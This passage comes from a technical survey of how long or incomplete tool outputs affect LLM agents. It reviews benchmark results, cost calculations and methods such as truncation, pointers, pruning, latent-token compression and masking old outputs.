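Another task, in which the agent must copy seven lines from a long text file given their line numbers, gives better evidence about length. Granite succeeded in all 24 attempts in which it fetched the lines one at a time. In the other six, it fetched a single block containing all seven lines, up to about 100 lines long, and failed every time because it lost count. DeepSeek also fetched the whole block in four attempts, but it asked the tool to number the lines, which made the output longer but much easier to use, and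 it succeeded in all four.

DeepSeek also failed by reading too little. In a task with four spreadsheets and six questions, it failed 10 of 30 attempts. In each failure, it had previewed only a few lines of each file, so it guessed which values the columns contained. For example, it counted "Northeast" and "Southeast" as part of "East", although they were separate regions in the data.

Roig ran the three models, all from 2025, without extended reasoning and with one tool call at a time. The counts show that these mistakes happen, but they do not reliably indicate how often current agents make them.

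### Outputs that leave out what the agent needs

Tools can also return too little. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a call that appears to succeed but returns an incomplete or otherwise inadequate result without alerting the agent. For example, a service might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might then report them as the full set.

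The researchers looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. A language model compared documentation, websites and code to find suspected faults in the tools. An agent then used the tools, and two of the researchers checked the results for 15 databases and similar resources, confirming 91 failures in 198 test cases. Because the test cases targeted suspected faults, this 46 percent failure rate does not apply to ordinary calls.

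Most of the failures began before the agent read anything. The researchers traced 52 to the interfaces that programs use to query the databases and 25 to wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. The most common problem, missing data or fields, occurred 38 times.

Some of the missing fields look like padding, but an agent may need them. One wrapper for a database of bacteria and viruses kept the database's own identifiers but removed those used by other databases, which shortened the output but made it hard for the agent to look up the same organism elsewhere. A wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, left out the field that shows which laboratory submissions contributed to the overall classification, so an agent that needs this information cannot get it from the output.

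Singh and colleagues also saw some outputs nearly as large as the agent's context window, but found no case where the agent received usable data and could not use it. They mostly tested tools one at a time, and suggest that tasks with several tools and steps might reveal more of these failures. The agent generally reported obvious errors, such as an unavailable service, but often did not say that a result might be incomplete.

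### Tasks rebuilt from user sessions

For *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted 200 tasks from sessions on DuMate, an agent platform from the Chinese technology company Baidu. They restored each user's request, earlier conversation and files to their state before the agent began the task, so the files include natural noise such as old versions, temporary notes and documents from unrelated work.

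The researchers ran five harnesses with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They then added distractor files, including backups, outdated versions, duplicates and files with conflicting values. At the highest of three levels, they created distractors for every file in a task's workspace, up to ten. The table gives the scores out of 100. A checklist determines 30 percent of each score, and a language model's rating of the finished work determines the rest.

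| Harness | Natural noise only | Most added noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.7 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.5 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.5 |

These drops measure the effect of the planted distractors. Niu and colleagues did not run the tasks without the natural noise, so how much harm that noise did is unknown. The distractors entered the agent's context only if the agent listed or opened them. Some contained wrong or corrupted values, so an agent could fail by trusting false information rather than by having too much to read.

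With the same model and added files, the fall ranged from 1.7 to 20.1 points, so the harness evidently affects how well an agent copes with a cluttered workspace. But DuMate had an advantage, because the tasks came from its own users and several of the researchers work at Baidu. It also used about 1.56 million tokens per task, more than four times as many as Claude Code with the same model, so its resistance to noise did not come from reading less overall.

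The researchers also examined 50 failed runs each from DuMate and Claude Code. These runs used four models and contained only the natural noise. The researchers attributed 36 percent of Claude Code's failures and 14 percent of DuMate's to not following the requirements or not finding the right context. This category combines several mistakes, and the researchers do not report how often a long output preceded one.

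### How much text agents read in everyday use

Benchmark runs are unusually short compared with logged sessions of ordinary use. Park and colleagues compared their own benchmark runs with two public collections of user sessions, TraceLab and FreeInference. The range for each benchmark covers the averages for different models.

| Source | Average length in tokens | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 19,000–43,000 | 8–63 |
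| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 28,000–62,000 | 10–72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 23,000–50,000 | 11–62 |
| OfficeQA Pro (document search) | 29,000–47,000 | 10–17 |
| TraceLab (user sessions) | 99,000 | 84 |
| FreeInference (user sessions) | 140,000 | 87 |

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their daily work. At the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. This median is higher than the average session length because long sessions contribute more steps. Half of the sessions had only one user request.

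In these coding sessions, the context grew by about 1,750 tokens on average after a tool call, including what the model wrote. Long contexts therefore came mostly from many moderate additions rather than a few very large outputs. Only 9.7 percent of sessions reached compaction, but 86.5 percent of compactions happened in the middle of a request, when losing the agent's plan could do the most harm.

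Larger production logs show the same combination of long inputs and short replies. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed about 2.2 million requests over four days. The median request had 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens and 200 to 500 output tokens, and no single benchmark reproduced this pattern. Some of this input comes from outside the tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of traffic from three deployed agents and found that the harness's own text and extra model calls also took up considerable space and computation.

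To protect privacy, TraceLab records only the size of tool outputs, not their contents, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether an agent overlooked something it had read. Two newer collections contain more detail. *SWE-chat* (2026) includes what tools returned in almost 18,000 coding sessions, and *AgentLogs* (2026) has step-by-step logs of 635,886 sessions on GitHub, including failed ones. Researchers could use these to study how the length of outputs relates to the results of real work, although difficult projects may produce both long outputs and failures.

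### The cost of keeping unused text

Park and colleagues calculate the price of one model call as:

> cost = *p*ᵣ*R* + *p*w*W* + *p*ᵤ*U* + *p*ₒ*O*

*R* is the number of tokens the model re-reads from the cache, *W* is new input the provider stores in the cache, *U* is new input it does not store, and *O* is the model's output. Each *p* is the corresponding price per token. The example below applies the listed prices for Claude Opus 5.5 to the median token counts from TraceLab, assuming the provider stores all new input.

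| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the context | 119,000 | $0.22 | $0.0262 |
| New input | 875 | $5.50 | $0.0048 |
| Output | 214 | $22.00 | $0.0047 |
| Total | | | $0.0357 |

Re-reading costs the least per token but makes up 73 percent of this call's cost. Park and colleagues found that its share of the cost grew with context length, from 13 to 53 percent in benchmark runs and from 30 to 73 percent in user sessions. Zhu and colleagues put the share at 59.5 percent across all their sessions, at the prices they used.

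At the prices in the table, storing a token costs as much as re-reading it 25 times. An output that stays in the context for 80 more calls therefore costs over three times as much to re-read as it did to store. Among runs with similar context lengths, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as those with fewer.

Much of this money appears to pay for text that the agent never uses again. The researchers estimate that agents used 27 percent of tool-output tokens and used nothing from 36 percent of outputs. These estimates cover only the benchmark runs, because the public logs do not contain the outputs. For file reads, the largest source of tool text, the share used was 29 percent. Agents often opened a whole file to find a few relevant lines.

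The researchers calculated these shares after the runs had finished, when they could see what the agent later mentioned. A harness has to select what to keep while the agent is still working, so the researchers describe the potential savings as a theoretical maximum.

### What Park and colleagues saved

Removing text from the context can cost more than it saves. When a harness edits text that is already in the cache, the provider must store everything after the edit again. The agent may also have to fetch something that the harness removed. Park and colleagues express the net saving as:

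> saving = *p*ᵣ*N*Δ − (*p*w*L* + cost of writing a summary) − cost of extra calls

Here Δ is the number of tokens removed, *L* is the number left to store again and *N* is the number of calls still to come. Suppose a harness removes 20,000 tokens and leaves 30,000, with no summary and no extra calls. At the prices above, storing the remaining text again costs $0.165 and each later call costs $0.0044 less, so the removal breaks even only after 38 calls, and many benchmark runs end before then.

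The researchers tested five ways to lower costs. The table shows the effect of each one alone, using GPT-6 Luna and a simple harness.

| Technique | What it does | Tasks | Cost compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compaction | Removes blank space and repeated lines before the model reads them | Coding | 95% |
| Garbage collection | Deletes old lines that a small prediction model expects the agent not to need | Coding | 88% |
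| Subtask stack | Replaces finished stages of work with a short record | Coding | 94% |
| File index | Lets the agent find files with a database query | Document search | 68% |
| Call batching | Asks the agent to combine independent tool calls | Coding | 102% |

Compaction removed only 14 percent of the text it processed, far less than the 73 percent that agents did not use. The researchers kept it cautious because they could not reliably predict which new lines the agent would need, and using a language model for these predictions cost more than it saved. The file index helped most because agents no longer had to search through folders step by step. Batching reduced steps by 19 percent, but the agent also made unnecessary calls.

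Together, the techniques cut the average cost by 23 percent and reduced accuracy by 3 percent of its original level, so a success rate of 70 percent would fall to about 68 percent. The largest saving for any pairing of model and harness was 35 percent. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percent for the larger models and by 7 percent for GPT-6 Luna, which sometimes misread the file index. Between 17 and 29 percent of tasks became more expensive, mostly those with little text to remove. Savings were greater in long runs, so they might be larger in user sessions, but the researchers did not test this.

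### Does verbosity still make agents less accurate?

Park and colleagues also ran 100 coding and command-line tasks with four harnesses. The fixed prompt of one, Claude Code, is more than 50 times as long as that of the simplest, which gives the model only a command line. Costs differed by a factor of up to 2.6, but models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed about the same number of tasks with each harness. The researchers conclude that current models are capable enough to find a solution with any of them.

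This suggests that extra text is now more a problem of cost than of accuracy. The savings experiment also suggests this, because accuracy fell slightly when some unused text was removed. It should have risen if that text were making the agents much less accurate. However, the techniques may also have removed useful text, which could have cancelled out a benefit.

The evidence is weaker for long tool outputs, because the researchers did not vary their length. The harnesses differed in their instructions and tools. Most of the extra text was padding, such as advice on how to present results to a user, and the agent was unlikely to mistake any of it for a file or value it needed. Agents with a command line can also limit what they read, for instance by printing only the lines that contain a certain word.

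The benchmark runs were also short. Some were about as long as one overlong output in Toolathlon, which contains about 25,000 tokens. User sessions were two to three times as long as the benchmark runs, and nobody measured how the choice of harness affected accuracy in those sessions.

Niu and colleagues found much larger differences between harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.8 and no added distractor files, scores ranged from 58.2 to 85.5. Their tasks involved office documents, web searches and disorderly folders. The test environment also had missing software and network failures, so a harness could score higher because it recovered better from errors, even if it handled long outputs no better. Still, the wide range shows that the harness's small effect on coding tasks may not apply to other kinds of work.

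## Shortening tool outputs before the model reads them

A tool or harness can shorten an output before it enters the agent's context. If the same agent completes more of the same tasks with shortened outputs than with full ones, the removed text was probably hurting its performance. The perfectly trimmed JSON responses described earlier are an example, but trimming them required knowing the answers in advance.

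Without the answers, the results are harder to interpret. Success may fall because a method removed something useful, even if most of what it removed was harmful. It may rise because the method did part of the agent's job by picking out the relevant evidence. Shortening an output can also lengthen the run if the agent notices a gap and makes extra calls to fill it.

### One response, three methods

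An example from *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) shows how much the methods differ. The paper's agent diagnoses system faults from recorded activity in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the example, a service is slow because it has too little processor time, and the agent must name the container (an isolated package of running software) responsible.

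The agent's listing tool returns 33,370 characters of JSON with two lists. Processes that started during the recording appear in the first list. Containers that were already running, including the faulty one, appear only in the second.

| Method | What the model reads | First list (118 records) | Second list (128 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The full response | 118 | 128 |
| Cut at 6,000 characters | The beginning, as broken JSON | 30 | 0 |
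| Pointer | A storage path | 0, all stored | 0, all stored |
| Code | What the agent's script prints | Those the script selects | Those the script selects |

Sehgal and colleagues tested only the cut on this response. The last two rows are inferred from how the methods work. The cut removes every record that could identify the faulty container. A pointer preserves all the data, but the agent learns nothing about the containers until it opens the stored data or passes it to another tool. A script can search all 246 records if the agent knows what to search for. The faulty container is one of five similar ones and about as active as the others, so a script that printed only the most active containers could easily miss it.

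### Returning fewer fields or pages

The simplest place to shorten an output is the tool itself. In its call, the agent names the fields it needs, sets a filter or asks for one page of results, and the tool returns only the requested data. In the *Night Ferry* example, requesting only the identifier, title and release date would reduce each record from 14 fields to three.

GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports a saving from removing line numbers. The file viewer in Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, used to put a number before every line, although the agent's editing tools no longer used them. Removing the numbers cut model costs by about 5 percent on benchmarks and 3 percent among users, with no detectable change in quality. Line numbers are essential in some other tasks. In Roig's study, DeepSeek copied the right lines from a long block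 because it had asked the tool to number them.

Returning results in pages works only if the agent asks for the next page when it needs one. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Petrova and colleagues showing that agents rarely request the rest of an overlong response. The agent that stopped after the first 100 products in the LOCA-bench shop made this mistake. The order of the results largely determines what such agents see.

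### Cutting at a fixed length

A harness can also truncate outputs by discarding whatever exceeds a length limit, usually from the end or the middle. This requires no knowledge of the task, but it removes text regardless of its content. In silent truncation, the harness does not tell the agent that anything is missing, so the agent may treat part of a list as the whole. This is one form of what Singh and colleagues call a silent failure. A log cut off between two lines is harder to recognize as incomplete than JSON with broken syntax.

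Sehgal and colleagues found that their own harness had shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool outputs over 720 runs. This was unnecessary, because even the longest prompt filled only 5.75 percent of the model's context window. JSON fields come in a fixed order, so the harness kept removing the same ones. When it shortened an output, one list still reached the model 99.3 percent of the time, and another only 4.7 percent. The agent diagnosed 40 to 55 of every 60 faults whose evidence was in the first list, and 0 to 24 of every 60 whose evidence was in the second. However, the second group of faults may also be inherently harder to diagnose.

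The researchers tested whether the cuts caused the failures by repairing the harness to keep records whole, then restoring the old cut. They also tried the old cut with the fields in reverse order, so that it removed the list containing the culprit. The table shows the number of correct diagnoses and the median counts per run for 15 runs with each version.

| Harness | Correct | Tool calls | Outputs cut | Calculations |
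|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 |
| Old cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 |
| Old cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 |

Reversing the fields and cutting the output made the agent do more work, but it still found the answer, although the researchers had predicted lower accuracy. The process at fault was the most active one in the recording, so it appeared near the top of every sorted table the agent made. Reversing the fields without cutting anything did not add work, so the missing text caused the increase.

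An agent may have no such alternative when the faulty service is inconspicuous. On the recording with the 33,370-character response, the agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and 0 of 5 with the old truncation. Even if the repair made no difference, all three successes would fall in the repaired group about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that truncation lowers accuracy.

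A notice about the missing text seems to help, especially when it advises the agent how to recover that text, for example by searching for specific lines. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 runs by coding agents and found 518 truncated outputs. Agents narrowed their query 76.9 percent of the time after a notice with such advice, compared with 44.0 percent after a bare notice. The comparison includes only 50 bare notices, which may have appeared in different situations, and the runs do not show whether the agents recovered the right text.

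Sehgal and colleagues checked seven agent frameworks and found two with general-purpose truncation that ignores the structure of the output. LangChain's core library keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. Three other frameworks do not shorten tool outputs.

The limits in the two coding agents discussed most here are higher:

- **Codex:** OpenAI's sample configuration keeps 12,000 tokens of each tool output, up from 10,000 in an earlier version, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. These are example values, and Codex uses a default for the model if the user sets no limit. According to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026), a single limit applied to every tool until that release, which added separate limits for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking tools to agents.
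- **Claude Code:** Anthropic's release notes explain that Claude Code saves an overlong MCP result to disk and gives the model a reference to the file. Developers can raise the limit for a particular tool to as much as 500,000 characters. An error message in Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code*, a help page from a tool provider, puts the default at 25,000 tokens and advises the agent to use pages or filters. For shell commands, an unofficial copy of the documentation, *Environment variables*, lists a separate limit above which Claude Code removes the middle of the output.

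### Storing the result and passing a pointer

A harness can avoid losing information by saving the full output. Labate and colleagues do this with a wrapper around each tool, which stores any large result in memory and gives the model a short path to it. The model can then pass this path to another tool in place of the data. The second tool's wrapper retrieves the data and runs the tool as usual. If the user needs to see the final result, the agent calls a separate tool to fetch it.

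The researchers tested the method with Llama 4 Maverick on the tool whose output is about 20 million tokens long. The agent had to generate a grid of numbers describing a molecule, then pass it to a second tool that searches for similar molecules. Without pointers, the run failed as soon as the first tool returned the grid, but with them the agent finished in about 34 seconds.

| Task, averages over 50 runs | Tokens without pointers | Tokens with pointers |
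|---|---|---|
| Find similar molecules | 20,822,181 (estimated) | 1,234 |
| List the ingredients in a safety document | 6,411 | 842 |

These counts appear to leave out part of what the model read. In the published record of one molecule search, the first model call alone used 1,594 tokens, and the four calls with recorded usage used 9,665 in total, which is still far below 20 million. In the safety-document task, where both methods worked, pointers also reduced the running time from 43 to 11 seconds.

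Labate and colleagues show that pointers make some otherwise impossible tasks possible, but they report no accuracy scores, so it is unclear whether the full text made the agent's decisions worse. The method suits this search because the model never has to interpret the grid. An agent that must read the stored output itself needs a way to open the relevant part, which the researchers leave for future work.

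Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of giving an agent tool output that it has to read. Their agents ran the chemistry simulator PHREEQC to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the simulator's report went straight into the context and was shortened only if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the harness saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers.

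Saving the report lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. It made no detectable difference for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simulator always gives the same result for the same input, so the researchers could rerun every simulation and find where each agent went wrong. The table gives the percentages for GPT-5.2 on the questions with numerical answers.

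| Step | Report in context | Report in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the correct value | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| Saw the value, if it had computed it | 96.6 | 90.7 |
| Answered correctly, if it had seen the value | 95.3 | 82.4 |
| All three steps | 59.8 | 46.7 |

Most of the loss came after the agent had computed the correct value. Agents could ask the simulator to write selected results to a second file, with more digits than the report. In one case, the report gave the acidity of a solution as 2.751 and the second file gave it as 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750. When the report was in a file, the three GPT models did not open it in 42 to 60 percent of runs, compared with about 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

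To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run twice, once with the report in its context and once with the report saved to a file. Saving the report to a file still lowered accuracy by 9.4 points. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, but telling them to answer from the report did. With the second instruction, agents that saw the correct value answered correctly about 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 was roughly as accurate as it had been with the report in its context.

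For GPT-5.2, the shorter context was therefore worse unless the agent was told which file to trust. GPT-5.1 also improved with this instruction, but it stayed about five points below its accuracy with the report in its context. With the report in a file and the added instruction, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent, about eight points higher than with the full report in its context. It also computed the correct value more often, so easier reading doesn't fully explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Sen and colleagues in which storing search results as files lowered accuracy for nine of ten combinations of harness and model.

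### Processing outputs in code

An agent can also call tools from a script, as in LOCA-bench, so that only what the script prints enters the context. The script can filter an output, combine it with other results or make further calls. The code in the earlier JSON tests did not shorten the models' input in this way.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared code with ordinary tool calls for controlling simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra used a robot arm for tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. In the first version, the agent used ordinary calls, and three camera images entered its context after every move. In the second, it received images only when it asked for them. In the third, it controlled the robot through Python scripts and requested images from within them. The table covers 200 tasks, except for the last two rows, which give averages for the 131 that the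 agent solved in all three versions.

| | Images after every move | Images on request | Control through code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83.0% | 68.5% | 94.0% |
| Failures from running out of model calls | 25 | 46 | 7 |
| Other failures | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| Model calls per task | 19.9 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
| Input tokens per task | 1.07 million | 1.07 million | 222,000 |

When fewer images were sent automatically, the agent made more calls, so the total amount the model read did not fall. Each run was limited to 40 calls, and 21 of the 29 additional failures happened because the agent ran out of calls. The images were often useful, and fetching them separately was inefficient.

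The code version did much better, and skipping images does not explain the gain, because 82 percent of its scripts on these tasks requested one. Within one model call, a script could move the arm, check whether it had arrived, close the gripper and request an image only if the task was unfinished. The agent made about 2.5 times fewer model calls than with ordinary tool calls and read about 1.8 times fewer tokens in each. Si and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the gain from 83.0 to 94.0 percent is evidence that control through code helps, but only weak evidence that shorter inputs do.

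### Pruning and summarising for the current task

Pruning deletes parts of an output and keeps the rest word for word, while summarising rewrites the output in fewer words. Both can take the agent's current goal into account. In task-specific pruning, a model reads the output and a description of what the agent is looking for, and the harness passes on only the lines the model selects. *Squeez* (2026) defines the ideal result as the smallest verbatim block of evidence the agent should read next. Keeping the original wording matters in programming, where an agent may need to copy a file path or error message exactly.

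*SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that pruning reduced token use by 23 to 38 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, and raised success by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. That is six or seven more repairs, which is only slight evidence that the deleted text was harmful. The method needs a separate model to score the lines, and the agent must describe its goal at every step. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) avoids both requirements by using the agent's own internal representation of the output to predict which lines to keep. It raised the success rate of MiMo-V2-Flash by 3.8 percent on the same benchmark.

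GitHub found the opposite when it tried RTK, a program that shortens the output of shell commands. Each output was shorter, but the average task used more tokens, cost more and took longer. When RTK left out something that mattered, Copilot reopened the original output or ran the command again. Copilot completed about as many tasks as before. GitHub gives no figures for the increase and limits the finding to the set-up and tasks it tested.

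GitHub then built its own compressor, and the first versions also made Copilot repeat work and complete fewer tasks. One of them shortened the output of `git diff`, which shows the changes in a set of files, and Copilot kept reopening the original. The version that GitHub eventually released treats outputs according to their type:

- **Source code, changes to files and output from arbitrary scripts:** unchanged.
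- **Search results:** grouped more compactly, with every match kept.
- **Installation, build and test logs:** shortened if this saves a substantial amount, with the full text saved for Copilot to open.

Copilot very rarely opened the saved originals in benchmark runs, which suggests that the compressor removed little of value. In a trial with users, the compressor lowered costs by 5.5 percent with no material loss of quality. Repetitive logs are padding, as line numbers are, and removing either saved money without a measurable gain in accuracy.

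Other attempts show the same tradeoff between saving tokens and keeping what the agent needs. Park and colleagues' cautious filter removed little text, and *CoACT* (2026) notes that more aggressive methods can make agents succeed less often or force them to take recovery steps that cancel the savings.

### Compressing outputs into latent tokens

Before a language model processes text, it converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A latent token is a vector that does not have to correspond to any word. Liu and colleagues' method, Coca-Cola, replaces each tool output with 128 latent tokens. A small language model reads the user's question, the agent's latest reasoning and the full tool output. An adapter converts the result into vectors that the agent's model can take as input, and the harness inserts these where the tool output would have gone.

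A latent token can in principle carry far more information than a text token. One text token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits. A vector with 1,000 usable numbers, each with four distinguishable values, could convey 2,000 bits. How much of this capacity the agent can use depends on training.

Liu and colleagues train the compressor and leave the agent's model unchanged. At each step of a recorded run, they calculate how likely the agent is to take each possible next action after reading the full output (*p*_full) and after reading the latent tokens (*p*_latent). Training reduces the following loss:

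> loss = λ₁ × KL(*p*_full ‖ *p*_latent) + λ₂ × (−ln *p*_latent(recorded action))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities *p*_latent are from *p*_full. It is the sum of *p*_full × ln(*p*_full / *p*_latent) over the possible actions. The second term is smaller when the agent is more likely to repeat the action in the recording. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term.

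Suppose that the full text leads the agent to search for Sébastien Buemi's year of birth with probability 0.8 and to repeat its earlier search with probability 0.2. If the latent tokens make the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.19. If the recorded action was the search for the year of birth, the second term is 0.69 before weighting. Restoring that search's probability to 0.8 would reduce the divergence to 0 and the second term to 0.22. The latent tokens can leave out every detail of the race without penalty, as long as the agent still makes the right search.

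Liu and colleagues compared Coca-Cola with the full text and three other methods. LongLLMLingua deletes less informative tokens, and LLMSummary has a language model write a summary. ICAE uses the same architecture as Coca-Cola but is trained to reconstruct the original text instead of preserving the next action. The agents used web search to answer questions from four sets. Most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA need a single fact, while those in 2Wiki and HotpotQA require combining several. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

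| Agent's model | Questions | Full text | LongLLMLingua | LLMSummary | ICAE | Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Natural Questions | 23.7 | 19.0 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | TriviaQA | 56.1 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2Wiki | 17.3 | 21.3 | 21.1 | 13.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | HotpotQA | 11.0 | 11.9 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Natural Questions | 21.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
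| GLM-4.7-Flash | TriviaQA | 41.5 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 51.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2Wiki | 26.5 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 28.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | HotpotQA | 20.5 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 23.5 |

Coca-Cola scored higher than the full text in all eight rows and cut the agent's token use by 70 to 89 percent and its running time by 24 to 56 percent. Some of the gains are small. The GLM scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each set has 200 questions, so the gain on 2Wiki would be three questions.

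Qwen's results on HotpotQA are the clearest sign that long outputs hurt performance. Qwen read the most text of any agent in the experiment, about 43,000 tokens per question, and three compression methods more than doubled its score. With GLM, however, the three alternatives to Coca-Cola lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases. Whether shortening the outputs helped depended on what the method kept.

An experiment with GLM on Natural Questions supports this. When the compressor was not given the question or the agent's reasoning, the score fell from 23.5 to 18.3 percent, below the 21.5 percent for the full text. When it was given both, the agent needed only 8 latent tokens per output to score 26.3 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, compared with 26.1 for the full text.

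The improvement over the full text is surprising because a compressor that perfectly reproduced the agent's behaviour after reading the full text would also reproduce its mistakes. The gain may come from the second term of the loss, which trains the compressor to favour the recorded actions, or from imperfect compression that happens to remove distractors. In the first case, some of the gain would come from what the compressor learned from the recorded actions, so the gain would overstate the harm done by the extra text.

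Liu and colleagues give an example in which the full text seems to mislead the agent. When asked what type of design Jens Risom introduced, the agent answered "Mid-Century Modern", a style the search results also associated with Risom. With latent tokens instead of the full text, it correctly answered "Scandinavian design". But the two searches shared only three of their five results, and the page with the right answer ranked third in one and first in the other, so compression may not explain the difference.

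Coca-Cola also needs direct access to the vectors that enter the agent's model. Developers can get this access with open models such as Qwen and GLM, but not through the usual text interfaces to commercial models. People cannot read latent tokens, so a developer who wants to know why an agent missed something cannot simply check what the compressor kept.

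## Removing or summarising outputs the model has already read

A harness can add a full output to the context and remove it after the model has read it. By then the agent has usually acted on the output and written down what it found, so a wrong guess about what it will need later does less harm than when the harness prunes text before the model reads it. Removing old outputs usually makes long runs cheaper, but it rarely makes coding agents more accurate unless they would otherwise run out of context space. Some methods delete instructions or evidence of mistakes that the agent still needs.

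### What each method keeps

Clearing, also called masking or elision, replaces the text of an old tool output with a short stub, such as "[Old tool result content cleared]". The agent's reasoning and tool calls stay in the context. In the *Night Ferry* example, the context would still show that the agent had searched for the film, but the agent would have to search again unless it had written down the identifier. Anthropic considers clearing one of the safest forms of compaction, because an agent rarely needs the raw result of a call made much earlier. Some harnesses also store the original output and give the agent a tool to reopen it.

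Full compaction summarises the whole history, including the user's messages, and the model usually writes the summary itself. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that an aggressive summary can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. It advises developers to make sure the summary captures everything relevant before they shorten it.

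An agent can also keep notes in a file and use them to continue with a fresh context. In Anthropic's example, Claude kept maps and tallies over thousands of steps while playing Pokémon, and read them after each reset. The agent chooses what to save as it works, rather than when the context is already full. Notes gave mixed results in the LOCA-bench tests.

*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, gives the default triggers for clearing and compaction. The recall trigger below comes from a harness built in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

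| Method | Trigger | What stays in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 100,000 tokens | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and the three latest outputs |
| Clearing with recall | 85% of the usable window | Messages, reasoning, tool calls, recent outputs and a tool for reopening the rest |
| Compaction | 150,000 tokens | A summary |
| Notes | The agent decides when to write | After a reset, the notes that the agent reads |

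*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes clearing outputs in batches so that the harness doesn't constantly edit cached text. When the next call would exceed a token limit, the harness replaces the oldest outputs until the context is below half the limit, then leaves the context alone until it fills up again.

### Masking compared with summaries

Summaries seem better than stubs because they keep some of the content. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The masking method kept the ten latest outputs and replaced older ones with stubs. The summary method waited until 31 turns had accumulated, then summarised the oldest 21 and kept the last ten in full. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

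| Model | Nothing removed | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

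Both methods roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups, and masking was usually slightly cheaper. Removing old outputs raised the success rate in three set-ups, but only by about 0.4 to 3 points, which is within the margin of error. A clearer rise would be expected if those outputs had been badly misleading the agents. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduced success, but their table marks both falls for Gemini with reasoning as statistically significant.

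Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with nothing removed. The researchers suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop, though they did not test this. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2 percent of the cost.

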